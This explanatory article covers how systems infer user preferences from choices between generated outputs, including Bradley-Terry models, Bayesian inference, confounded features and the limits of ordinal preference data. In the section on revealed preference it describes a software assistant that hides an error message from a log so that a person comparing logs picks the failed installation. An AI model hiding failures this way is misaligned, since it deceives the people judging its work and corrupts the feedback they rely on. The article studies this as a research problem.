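# Inferring What a User Wants from Choices Between Generated Outputs

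## Selections, preferences and intent

Systems that generate images, text or computer code often learn what a person wants by showing outputs and recording the person's choices. An image generator offers two pictures, a chat assistant puts a thumb button under its answer, and a company training a language model pays people to compare thousands of pairs of answers. Each of these produces a *selection*, which is a recorded binary choice, either of one output over another or to accept or reject a single output. The outputs shown are the *candidates*. The system uses the selection to estimate what the person wants, then produces the next output. Much of the standard methodology comes from statisticians and economists, who studied this kind of inference with tasters and shoppers long before computers generated pictures.

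Suppose a user asks an image generator for a hiking club poster. The system shows two. Poster A is a watercolour in warm colours, with no people. Poster B is a photograph in cool colours, with people. The user clicks A.

### What the click might show

The click shows at least that this user chose A when offered A and B on this occasion. Even an accidental click counts as a choice in this sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person rates one thing above another. A user can therefore prefer poster A to poster B while thinking both are poor, and that preference covers only those two posters. A preference is also a state of mind, while a choice is an action, so a user's choice may not match their preference. A user who likes B better may still click A by accident, because A loaded first, or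 because they believe photographs cost more to print.

The user's *intent* is what they want from the present task, whether or not they have said it or could say it. For example, the poster may have to catch the eye from across a room, or the club's members may not have agreed to appear in pictures. The user may choose A over B even if A serves that intent badly. Even a user who wanted a trail map would have had to pick one of the two.

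*Taste* is the broadest term and means a person's lasting leanings across tasks, such as a liking for short answers or for watercolours. Someone who wants a watercolour for a hiking club may well want a photograph when selling a car. Concluding from one click that a user likes watercolours means assuming a preference, a reason for it and a habit.

Economists have tried to do without some of these distinctions. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. On this approach, known as revealed preference, a shopper who takes one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the one taken. The theory still requires choices to be consistent, so a person who takes X when Y is available should not take Y and leave X when choosing from another set that contains both. The idea was highly influential, but most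 economists continued to refer to mental states.

One objection to the behaviourist reading also applies to generated outputs. People choose according to what they believe about the options, and their beliefs can be wrong. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe a software assistant that fails to install a graphics driver. In one run the log shows the error message, and in another the assistant has hidden it. A person comparing the two logs picks the one without the error. They wanted a successful installation and wrongly believed that log showed one, but treating their choice as a bare revealed preference would imply that they prefer failed installations with hidden errors.

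### Explicit and implicit intent

Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and sorted them by what each system assumes about its user. They define intent as the condition that a user's desire or intention places on what the system should bring about. Intent is explicit when the user expresses that condition directly, for example by stating a request, setting a slider or pointing at an object. It is implicit when the system has to infer a substantial part of the condition from sources such as examples, rough sketches or behaviour the user did not direct at the system.

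In requesting a hiking-club poster, the user states its purpose but doesn't specify medium, colour or people. By clicking on A, the user explicitly adds only that they chose it over the other poster. What made A better remains implicit, although the next poster depends on it.

Ram and colleagues distinguish several reasons why a user might not mention a detail. The user may not care whether the poster shows people, so any reasonable choice will do. They may have wanted a watercolour from the start without saying so. Or they may have formed a preference only when they saw the two posters. The click on A does not show which of these is true.

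Designers rely heavily on selections, and the usual defence is that people can often recognise a good result without being able to describe it; the review quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "we can know more than we can tell". Generating candidates has also become easy. But Ram and colleagues found that systems fall back on recognition even when the user already knows what they want. Recognition suits these cases poorly, because picking from a closed set works only if the set contains what the user wants. For example, a user who wants a woodcut cannot ask for one by choosing between two images that aren't woodcuts.

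### The forms a selection takes

When a user picks one of two outputs, the record shows which one they chose and which they rejected. It doesn't show why, by how much they preferred it, or whether either output was good enough to use. Some interfaces accept other answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's comparisons of short video clips. People could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say that they could not compare them. In the training data, a tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and pairs that people could not compare were omitted. An interface that allows no tie, no "neither" and no abstention imposes a *forced choice*, so a user who finds A and B equally good but picks A leaves the same record as one who is sure of A.

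When a user picks one of four posters, the click shows that this poster beat the other three, but not how those three compare. A log that keeps only the chosen image discards most of what the click could have shown, because interpreting the choice requires knowing what was rejected. For example, choosing one of four watercolours is no evidence that the user prefers watercolour.

When a user accepts an output, the record does not show what they compared it with. A user who accepts a poster may have compared it with the one they had imagined, with having no poster, or with the trouble of asking again. Their standard can also change, and an hour before the printer closes they may accept what they would have rejected that morning. A rejection does not show which feature was at fault or what the user would have accepted instead.

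A thumbs up or down resembles acceptance or rejection, but the user already has the output and can ignore the buttons, so a missing rating may mean almost anything. Users who do give a rating may also have less information than the system had. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's users rate answers without seeing the online content that the system consulted.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A system needs an assumption about how people choose to turn their selections into numbers. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to sensory testing, where no instrument measures how good something tastes and people judge more easily with few samples. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already developed the same model in the 1920s while rating chess players.

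The model assigns every output a *utility*, a number standing for how good that output is for a given user. Machine-learning papers often call it reward. Writing u(A) and u(B) for the utilities of the two posters, the chance that the user picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Only the gap between the utilities matters. The chance of picking A is 50% when the gap is 0, and rises to about 73% when A's utility is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2 and 95% when it is higher by 3. The gap equals the *log odds*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of picking A to the chance of picking B. A user whose true gap is 1 in favour of A will still pick B about one time in four, so a single click on B does not refute the hypothesis that A is better for them.

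Other curves could be used here. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927 that uses the normal distribution. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice. Perhaps the plainest justification it collects for Bradley-Terry is that odds should multiply. If a user picks A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over a third poster C at 3 to 1, then they should pick A over C at 6 to 1. Bradley-Terry is the only model that satisfies this rule for all triples of outputs.

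The rule can predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Bradley describes a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, in which the third and fourth versions were never compared with each other. Their estimated strengths, 0.23 and 0.14, imply that tasters would pick the third over the fourth about 62% of the time. In his experience, the model usually fitted data from food and consumer testing well. When it didn't, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed the judgments whenever that item appeared. A poster that shows people could easily be such an item if the other posters show none.

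Utility is also specific to a person. In an example from the 1952 paper, two judges each compared roast pork from pigs fed three different diets, judging every pair of diets five times. The first judge picked diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second picked it in seven. Their combined picks for the three diets were 8, 12 and 10, which suggest a near indifference that neither judge had.

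In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave a formula that extends this to slates, in which the chance of picking A is exp(u(A)) divided by the sum of exp(u) over every candidate shown. If u(A) is 1 higher than both u(B) and u(C), the user picks A from the three about 58% of the time. The click enters the calculation once, with that probability, because treating it as two independent wins, over B and over C, would overstate the evidence. Luce's formula also implies that the odds between A and B stay the same whatever else is on the slate, but people do not always behave that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last piece of fruit in the basket, an apple, but would take the apple if there were also an orange.

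Christiano and colleagues brought the Bradley-Terry model into deep learning. They trained a neural network to estimate the reward at each moment of a clip, adjusting it until the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the clips' total rewards, predicted people's choices as well as possible. A second program then learned to earn high predicted reward. The clips lasted one or two seconds, people took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method suits tasks like this, where people can recognise the behaviour they want but could not demonstrate it.

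### From a selection back to the user

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts choices from utilities. To infer utilities from a recorded click, a system can use Bayes' rule. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis about the user. It multiplies each probability by the chance that the user would have made that selection if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. The result is the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next selection.

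Suppose a system considers its user equally likely to favour A by a utility gap of 2 or to be indifferent. A click on A has an 88% chance if the user favours A and a 50% chance if the user is indifferent, so one click raises the probability that the user favours A only modestly, from 50% to about 64%. A click doesn't change the relative probabilities of hypotheses under which it was equally likely. This is the difficulty with the posters, where preferences for watercolour, warm colours and the absence of people all predict a click on A.

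More clicks resolve some uncertainty, but not all of it. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would fix its value. Adding 10 to every poster's utility leaves the gaps between them, and therefore all choice probabilities, unchanged, so no number of comparisons could reveal the difference. Lang and colleagues restate the general result that, if people choose as the model assumes, the full set of choice probabilities fixes utilities up to an added constant, because each probability corresponds to exactly one gap. Unlimited comparisons would therefore establish how far A is ahead of B on the model's scale, but not whether A is any good. Acceptances and rejections do provide evidence of whether A is good, but only relative to the user's unrecorded standard.

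Whether this gap in knowledge does harm depends on the use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the application. A system that only has to choose the better of two posters can ignore the missing constant, but one that has to decide whether to print A or try again needs other evidence.

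These guarantees also hold only if people choose the way the model assumes. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe two clips of a fast car. In one, it speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends before the crash. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The usual method counts only the rewards within each clip, so it favours the first, where nothing bad has happened yet. The researchers suspect that most people would prefer the second, and they propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it departs from the best available decisions. The regret model predicted the preferences they collected from people in a simple simulated driving world better than the usual one did. A system that made the usual assumption could still explain a choice of the second clip, either as chance or by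 learning a different reward, such as one that penalises driving towards the wall.

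## Which difference between two outputs explains a choice

The two hiking club posters differ in medium, in colour and in whether they show people. To see how far the click on A narrows the possibilities, suppose that exactly one of these three attributes matters to the user, and that the system knows neither which one nor in which direction. That gives six hypotheses: the user wants a watercolour or a photograph, warm colours or cool ones, no people or people. Give each a prior probability of 1/6, and suppose the user picks the poster with the wanted attribute 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

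P(watercolour, given a click on A) = (1/6 × 0.9) / (3 × 1/6 × 0.9 + 3 × 1/6 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.30

Warm colours and no people also rise to 0.30, while photograph, cool colours and people each fall to 0.033. The system has learned which direction a preference is likely to take, since a liking for photographs now looks unlikely, but not which attribute matters. The probability that medium is the relevant attribute is one in three both before the click and after it (0.30 plus 0.033). Showing the same two posters again would not help, because even after many clicks on A the three remaining explanations would each have a probability of one third. A second pair that combines the attributes differently would start to separate them.

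This ambiguity may not matter for the next poster, because another warm watercolour without people fits all three explanations. It matters when a request conflicts with one of the attributes, for instance when the club asks for a picture of its members at the summit. The system then has to drop that attribute without knowing whether it was the one the user cared about.

### At most one bit per answer

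Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Six equally likely hypotheses carry log₂ 6, or 2.58, bits of uncertainty. After the click, 2.05 bits remain, so the click removed 0.53 bits.

A choice between two outputs yields at most one bit of information on average, however rich the outputs are. It yields a full bit only if the user was equally likely to pick either output and each hypothesis about the user predicts the choice with certainty. Errors reduce the information, so a user who follows the relevant attribute 90% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits per choice. A choice the system could have predicted provides even less.

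The limit becomes severe as the number of attributes grows. Suppose posters vary in twenty ways, and the user may like, dislike or not care about each. That makes about 3.5 billion possible users, or 31.7 bits. If all of them are equally likely at the start, identifying one takes at least 32 clicks from a user who never errs, and at least 60 from one who is right 90% of the time. A pick from four posters can provide up to two bits, but if a system knows much about a user after a handful of clicks, most of that knowledge must still come from its prior.

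### Features that travel together

Pooling clicks from many requests does not necessarily show which difference explains a choice, because features of generated outputs tend to occur together. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat each pair of outputs like a treatment in a trial and the person's choice as the outcome. Separating the effects of two features requires data that contains every combination of them. Complete answers are rarely short, for example, so a log of choices between chat answers contains few answers that are both complete and short. No amount of data can separate the effects of two features that always occur together, and it takes a great deal of data if they nearly always do.

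The researchers tested the second situation with a simulated chooser that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and following instructions at three quarters. They trained reward models on its choices between language model answers, without showing the models either score. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training data, the reward models correctly predicted 69.3% of new choices of the same kind, and 64.5% of choices where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. With a training correlation of 0.6 the figures were 67.8% and 59.7%, and at 0.9 they were 67.6% and 57.8%. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since the two scores correlated at 0.63 across the whole dataset.

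The first figure in each pair hardly changes, so a developer who tests the model only on new choices between similar outputs would see almost nothing wrong. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that passes this test but still produces poor behaviour when a system optimises it. The test misses the problem because an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, which moves it away from the outputs people compared. For example, if people chose images because they were watercolours but the model learned to reward warm colours, a system optimising that reward may produce very orange photographs.

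Users usually write the requests whose answers they judge, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also identify as a less obvious source of confusion. Medical experts ask specialised questions and tend to like the jargon-filled answers they receive. A model that pools their choices with everyone else's may predict that users in general like jargon. In a further simulation, half the choosers judged answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of request, all three models tested scored below 55% on the other kind, barely better than guessing. Mixing the requests raised accuracy, and so did a model designed to ignore the type of request. The researchers still put more hope in changing how developers collect the data, by varying features deliberately and asking people for their reasons.

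### The inversion problem

People also click for reasons unrelated to the content of the outputs. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) calls this wider difficulty an inversion problem. It arises when a designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but the data record only behaviour. Reasoning backwards from the behaviour requires a theory of how the mental state produces it. The paper compares the task to sonar. A submarine's crew hears only how long each ping takes to return, and needs the physics of sound in water to turn those times into distances.

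Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner cannot resist Doritos and used to cope by buying only a few small bags. Because the owner eats Doritos quickly, the pantry orders more bags, and bigger ones. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner is worse off. More data would improve the predictions but not correct the mistake, because the eating record doesn't distinguish food the owner is glad to have eaten from food the owner regrets.

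Some people click whichever poster comes first. Suppose we add "picks the first poster" and "picks the second poster" to the six hypotheses, make all eight equally likely, and show A first. After the click, four explanations each have a probability of 0.225. A system that leaves out position divides its probability among the other explanations, and so becomes too confident about watercolour. Search engines had the same problem, because people click highly ranked results even when a lower one answers the question better. Eye-tracking studies measured the effect, and rankings improved once engineers allowed for it.

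Kleinberg and Mullainathan take this as evidence that a partial correction can be valuable. They suggest comparing behaviours that need different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and commenting on it. They also suggest asking a small sample of people directly what they want, then using the answers to interpret everyone else's clicks.

Their account depends on defining a preference as what a person would choose with more deliberation, which they concede nobody can hope to measure. This standard seems right for snacks. It is less clearly right for a poster that has to catch the eye of someone walking past, where the user's quick reaction may be a better guide than ten minutes of reflection.

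### What else was on offer

The meaning of a click also depends on the alternatives. If poster B had been a watercolour in cool colours with no people, the same click on poster A would have suggested only a preference for warm colours.

A pick also doesn't show that the user approves of the output, since they may have chosen the less bad of two poor posters. A system that counts every pick as a success will therefore have the same record whether its posters are excellent or dreadful. Comparisons determine utilities only up to an added constant, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that this constant can differ from one prompt to the next. Comparisons made within each request therefore can't show whether the system did better on the poster or on last week's birthday card.

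The alternatives sometimes give extra information about what a user wants. In *Implied Feedback* (2013), Parikh and Grauman studied people who were searching for a particular picture and could comment on any one of several images on the screen. Someone who wants a white puppy might see a white kitten, an elephant and an angry white dog. "Not like this" is true of the elephant, but people are more likely to say it about the angry dog because it is nearly right. Their choice of which image to comment on is therefore a clue to the target.

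To use such clues, the researchers showed people a target image and eight random images, and asked them to help an imaginary partner guess the target. About 60 people produced some 1,200 comments for each of three collections (shoes, faces and outdoor scenes). The researchers then trained a ranking function on features that compare the image a person commented on with the ones they passed over. In one search, a person asked for something shinier than a certain shoe. The older method favoured the shiniest shoes in the collection and ranked the target 953rd out of 1,000. The new method also factored in the shinier shoes on the screen that the person had ignored, so it favoured shoes that were only slightly shinier and ranked the target 93rd.

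With comparative comments, the method moved the target up by as much as 10 percentile points on average, with the largest gain on shoes. The gains were smaller with plain "like this" and "not like this" comments, and accuracy fell in two of the six tests. What the method learned on one collection also worked on the others, which suggests that it had learned people's search habits. However, the searchers had more freedom than most users of generators, who are given two images and one obvious question. They were also trying to help a partner, and people who click without thinking about how the system will interpret their choices may provide fewer clues.

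### From Weights to Words

People resolve most of this ambiguity with common sense. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most of us would guess that small classes were part of the reason, and nobody would suggest that the student chose Brown because it comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard preference model has no such background knowledge. It represents each option as an embedding, a list of numbers (here 4,096) that a neural network computes from a description, and gives each number a weight. Twenty choices cannot determine 4,096 weights, so very different sets of weights fit the choices equally well.

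Language models, however, can list sensible reasons for a choice when someone asks for them. The method turns those reasons into a short list of named dimensions, in five stages:

1. A program samples 100 pairs of options from a collection, ranging from very similar pairs to very different ones.
2. For each pair, a language model writes five general reasons to choose one option and five to choose the other.
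3. The language model merges these roughly 1,000 reasons into recurring themes, then condenses the themes into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends. The dimensions for films include emotional depth, humour intensity and family-friendly content.
4. The language model compares options on one dimension at a time. It judges each pair twice with the order reversed, and the program keeps only consistent verdicts. A Bradley-Terry model converts the verdicts into a score for every option.
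5. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the space of embeddings that best reproduces the scores.

Each dimension now has a readable name and a direction that a preference model can use. When someone makes a choice, the system takes the difference between the two options' embeddings and measures how far it extends along each named direction. This projection replaces 4,096 numbers with 10 or 15, few enough that the model can begin to learn from a handful of choices. It also discards much of the difference between options. For films, the ten directions capture only about 15% of the variation. Someone who picks films for a favourite actor would be hard to model this way, since no dimension covers actors.

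The names also let people correct the system. After a choice, the interface can show inferences about the three dimensions on which the options differ most, in sentences such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One version lets the person affirm or remove each inference, while the other lets them move it along a five-level scale, which for films runs from "prefer to skip" to "love". With the posters, a user could remove the inferences about colour and people and keep the one about watercolour.

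The system averages these responses into a second estimate of the person's weights, θ̄. It then chooses the final weights θ to minimise

(misfit to the choices) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The misfit term comes from the Bradley-Terry model. The middle term keeps the weights small, and the last term pulls them towards what the person affirmed or edited, with strength μ.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments with preregistered hypotheses and tests. In one, 450 people made 20 choices about moral dilemmas, each time picking the action that was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people made 20 choices between films they might watch right now. Within each experiment, a third of the participants only made choices, a third also affirmed or removed inferences, and a third edited them on the scale. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the same person's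 other choices.

The table gives the gains in percentage points. The "live" columns use the settings that ran during the experiment, and the "tuned" columns use settings such as μ that the researchers chose afterwards using data from other participants.

| Participants' task | Baseline | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
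| Affirm or remove | Named dimensions, no feedback | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Edit on a scale | Named dimensions, no feedback | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The strongest result, in the top row, is that ten named dimensions predicted choices clearly better than ten random directions in both experiments. It is less clear whether the meaning of the dimensions was responsible. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which options vary most, regardless of what those directions mean, did somewhat worse than the named dimensions on dilemmas and about as well on films. For films, then, the main advantage of the names may be that people can read them.

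With tuned settings, both kinds of feedback improved accuracy on dilemmas, and affirming or removing inferences helped more than the finer scale. On films, only the scale helped. With the live settings, the only gain distinguishable from chance was 1.8 points, from affirming or removing inferences on dilemmas. Feedback helped most after the first few choices and less as choices accumulated.

At the end of the session, participants who had given feedback compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used the feedback and one that did not. They preferred the summary that used it in both experiments, and the preference was more than twice as strong on films as on dilemmas. Yet on films, with the live settings that produced those summaries, feedback improved accuracy in predicting participants' choices by only 0.1 and 0.5 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

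Users may have approved of the summaries simply because they recognised their own edits. If so, approval is poor evidence that a summary is accurate, and a product team that measures success by approval will be misled. But the inversion problem allows an explanation more favourable to the summaries. The choices were about what to watch right now, and someone who loves emotionally deep films may still pick a comedy after a tiring day. The summary could then describe the person's taste accurately without helping to predict what they choose that day. The experiments cannot distinguish these explanations, because they tested the summaries only against immediate choices of this kind.

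The evidence is thinner for generated outputs. The researchers also derived 15 dimensions for language model answers, including conciseness, structure and depth, but did not test them on people. These dimensions accounted for only 6% of the variation between answers and overlapped with one another more than the dimensions for films did.

### Whether stated reasons can settle it

The simplest remedy is to ask users why they clicked, though how much the answer helps depends on how well they know their own reasons. In the poster example, if users always name the relevant attribute correctly, the answer supplies 1.58 bits, three times as much as the click, and "because it's a watercolour" raises the probability of that hypothesis from 0.30 to 0.90. If they name the right attribute only 70% of the time, and otherwise name one of the other two at random, the same answer supplies 0.40 bits and raises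 the probability to 0.63.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people can accurately report why they chose something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses, and sometimes do not know that something influenced them. People can also invent reasons for choices they never made. Later studies compared how important people say each attribute is with how important their choices imply it is. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, an article on how parents choose schools, correlations between different ways of measuring such weights typically fall between 0.40 and 0.70.

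More recent work suggests that people can often report what drove their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, and then reported how much each of nine attributes had mattered. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights that best fitted each person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a person's choices inferred the weights less accurately than that person reported them, which suggests that the choosers were not merely working out their reasons from their own behaviour.

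These results support asking users about their general priorities after many choices more strongly than they support asking about a single click, because participants had made 100 similar decisions and the researchers supplied the list of attributes. A user looking at two posters may have no word for what they liked. The figure for films was lower, perhaps because reports get worse as options become harder to describe.

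A system can also draw conclusions from what a user leaves out. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which features mattered and treat the rest as irrelevant to that comparison. If the user mentions only the watercolour, the system adds to its data imaginary comparisons in which the posters have swapped colours, or swapped whether they show people, and the watercolour still wins. In a study with 36 people choosing between imaginary mushrooms, reward models trained with such answers were more accurate than models trained on choices alone, especially when few features mattered. People who gave the fuller answers did not report significantly more frustration, but with twelve people per group, only a large difference would have been significant.

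However, the participants were following scoring rules the researchers had given them, so they knew why each mushroom was better. Real users have to work out their reasons, and they leave some out. Someone who says "because it's a watercolour" may also have wanted a poster without people and thought that too obvious to mention.

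## How strongly the user prefers the chosen output

A selection shows which of two outputs is better for a user (*ordinal* information), but not by how much (*cardinal* information). A user who explains a selection by saying "because it's a watercolour" has given a reason for it, but hasn't said how much the difference mattered.

Order is enough for a system that only has to deliver the better of two posters. It can mislead a system that has to apply one decision to several tasks. Suppose the hiking club wants a single visual style for everything it prints. Style P is decorative, style Q is plain, and the user would score the results like this:

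| Task | Style P | Style Q | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 7 | 6 | P |
| Newsletter | 7 | 6 | P |
| Route map | 0 | 10 | Q |
| Total | 14 | 22 | P wins two of three |

Style P wins two of the three selections, yet Q is worth 8 points more in total, because the map is unreadable in P's decorative style. No way of counting the selections could show this, because a user who scored the map 6 in style P and 7 in style Q would make the same three selections, and for that user P is the better style.

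*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) bases an impossibility proof on this idea. It considers two language models that differ on two prompts, each better on one. Two developers may agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their ordinal data are identical however many comparisons they collect, so any training method gives both developers the same model, and one of them gets the model they like less.

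The strength of a preference also matters when results are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of a choice between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. Knowing that a user prefers a good result to a mediocre one, and a mediocre one to a catastrophic one, isn't enough to determine which action they would prefer.

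### What inconsistency reveals

The standard reply is that a system can infer how strong a preference is from how consistently the user chooses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this user would pick P for the poster about 73% of the time and Q for the map 99.995% of the time. With enough repeated selections on each task, the system could use the log odds to estimate gaps of 1, 1 and −10, which total 8 points in favour of Q. It would have to analyse each task separately, because if it pooled the selections, P would win about 49% of them and the two styles would look nearly equal.

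Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this kind leave less ambiguity about the user's utility than error-free ones, which reveal only how the user ranks the outputs. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited repetitions of each comparison.

Even under those conditions, the method recovers utility only up to an added constant, and in units that depend on the assumed noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that doubling both the noise and every utility leaves every choice probability unchanged. If the amount of noise is unknown, the same selections could therefore come from a careful user who mildly prefers watercolours or a careless user who strongly prefers them.

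Estimating the gap can take impractically many selections, especially when the gap is large. A user with a gap of 5 picks the weaker output about once in 150 selections, and a user with a gap of 10 about once in 22,000. After 100 selections, the first user has about an even chance of never having picked the weaker output, in which case the two users' records look the same. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of answers.

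A reward model can partly make up for this by generalising from similar pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that a single selection alone would push the estimated gap towards infinity, and that the smoothness of neural networks helps keep estimates reasonable. In their simulations, a Bradley-Terry model trained on 50 comparisons estimated gaps whose sizes had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.53 with the true ones, so ordinary selections carry a little information about preference strength.

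The noise in people's choices may also have little to do with how much a difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. People would choose the corrected answer almost every time in both cases, so Bradley-Terry would treat both corrections as equally important. A near-even split may reflect inattention, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows, or disagreement among the people whose choices are combined in a dataset.

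### How much a training method can lose

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, work out how costly the lack of cardinal information can be. Their subject is post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Their argument has four premises:

1. The model already contains a set of strategies for answering, such as going straight to an answer or repeatedly going back to check for mistakes. Post-training only changes which strategy the model uses for which request.
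2. The model sorts requests into internal categories and chooses a strategy, or a random mix of strategies, for each category. Requests far outnumber both categories and strategies, so the model has to treat many different requests alike.
3. The developer wants the highest average utility across requests.
4. The developer has perfect ordinal data. For every request and every pair of strategies, an error-free judge identifies the better answer.

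The researchers acknowledge that how post-training works is actively debated. To support the first premise, they cite evidence that base models already display reasoning behaviours and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well.

Each internal category is then like a district in an election, where requests are the voters and strategies are the candidates. The district must elect one candidate from ballots that show how voters rank the candidates but not how strongly they prefer one to another. Suppose strategy A is worth 1 on two requests and 0 on a third, B is worth 0 on the first two and 1 on the third, and C is worth 0.9 on all three. C has the highest total, 2.7 against 2 for A and 1 for B, but ranks first on none of them. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects A. Earlier work had shown that standard reward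 learning from human comparisons is equivalent to this rule.

Other training methods have the same problem. Suppose a model has 100 strategies and receives ten equally large groups of requests that it cannot tell apart, each with a different favourite strategy. However a method divides the model's use of strategies, the model will use at least one of the ten favourites no more than 10% of the time. The rankings are consistent with that strategy being worth 1 to the group that favours it, while that group gains almost nothing from any other strategy and every other group gets about 0.01 from every strategy. The method would then achieve an average utility of about 0.019, while always using the neglected strategy would achieve 0.109, nearly six times as much.

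Zhao and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every model and every training method that relies on order, if there are enough requests. In the worst case, the ratio of the best achievable result to the actual one grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies.

A judge's errors can indicate how strongly the user prefers one output. In this version of Bradley-Terry, the judge picks A with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), where u is utility, without the exponentials in the usual formula. With such a judge, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one request produce the same 90% choice rate as utilities of 0.009 and 0.001 on another, so we can't tell from the choices that the first request matters a hundred times more.

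Earlier researchers had reached positive results with the usual exponential formula for noise, because it leaves an unknown constant to add to each request's utilities, which raises or lowers every strategy equally. Noise based on ratios instead leaves an unknown multiplier, which changes how much each request counts. Whether users' choices contain enough information therefore depends on an assumption about human error that, as Zhao and colleagues note, developers mostly cannot verify.

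Their experiment suggests how a judge might pass over a useful strategy. They gave Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human judge, pairs of correct answers in which only one included checks or revisions of earlier reasoning. On mathematics problems, it chose the more direct answer 78% of the time under standard instructions and 94% under brief ones. On a second set of problems, the figures were 52% and 70%. Checking doesn't help when the model has made no mistake, but it may still be the better policy overall.

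### What the theorems imply for one user

These are worst-case results about training a model for a vast range of requests. A user who wants one poster makes a single request, and the system can ask about it directly. The user's ranking is then enough to find the best of the posters shown, and the general form of the bound implies no loss. The theorems also prove only that a bad case exists, with utilities chosen to make a particular method fail. They don't establish how often real users have such utilities.

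The simpler argument from the three printed items applies more directly. It holds for any system that carries a conclusion from one task to another, without a special theory of language models. A system that saves "prefers decorative style" after two selections can ruin the map by applying that preference to it. A designer could avoid this by keeping a separate preference for each task, but the system would then have fewer selections from which to learn each one.

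Skalse and colleagues find that when outcomes are random, even error-free comparisons don't generally contain enough information to choose the best actions. Image generators are random, because the same prompt can produce a superb poster or a bad one. Even within one task, a system choosing between an adventurous prompt and a safe one needs a measure of how much better the superb poster would be, not just a ranking.

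### Asking how much better

The obvious remedy is to ask users how strongly they prefer the chosen output. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the worst-case loss below a fixed factor using few cardinal questions, which ask for a numerical rating. The number of questions is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. However, people may find it hard to give numbers. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) models an easier question, whether a preference is strong or weak, and notes that many datasets already include such labels.

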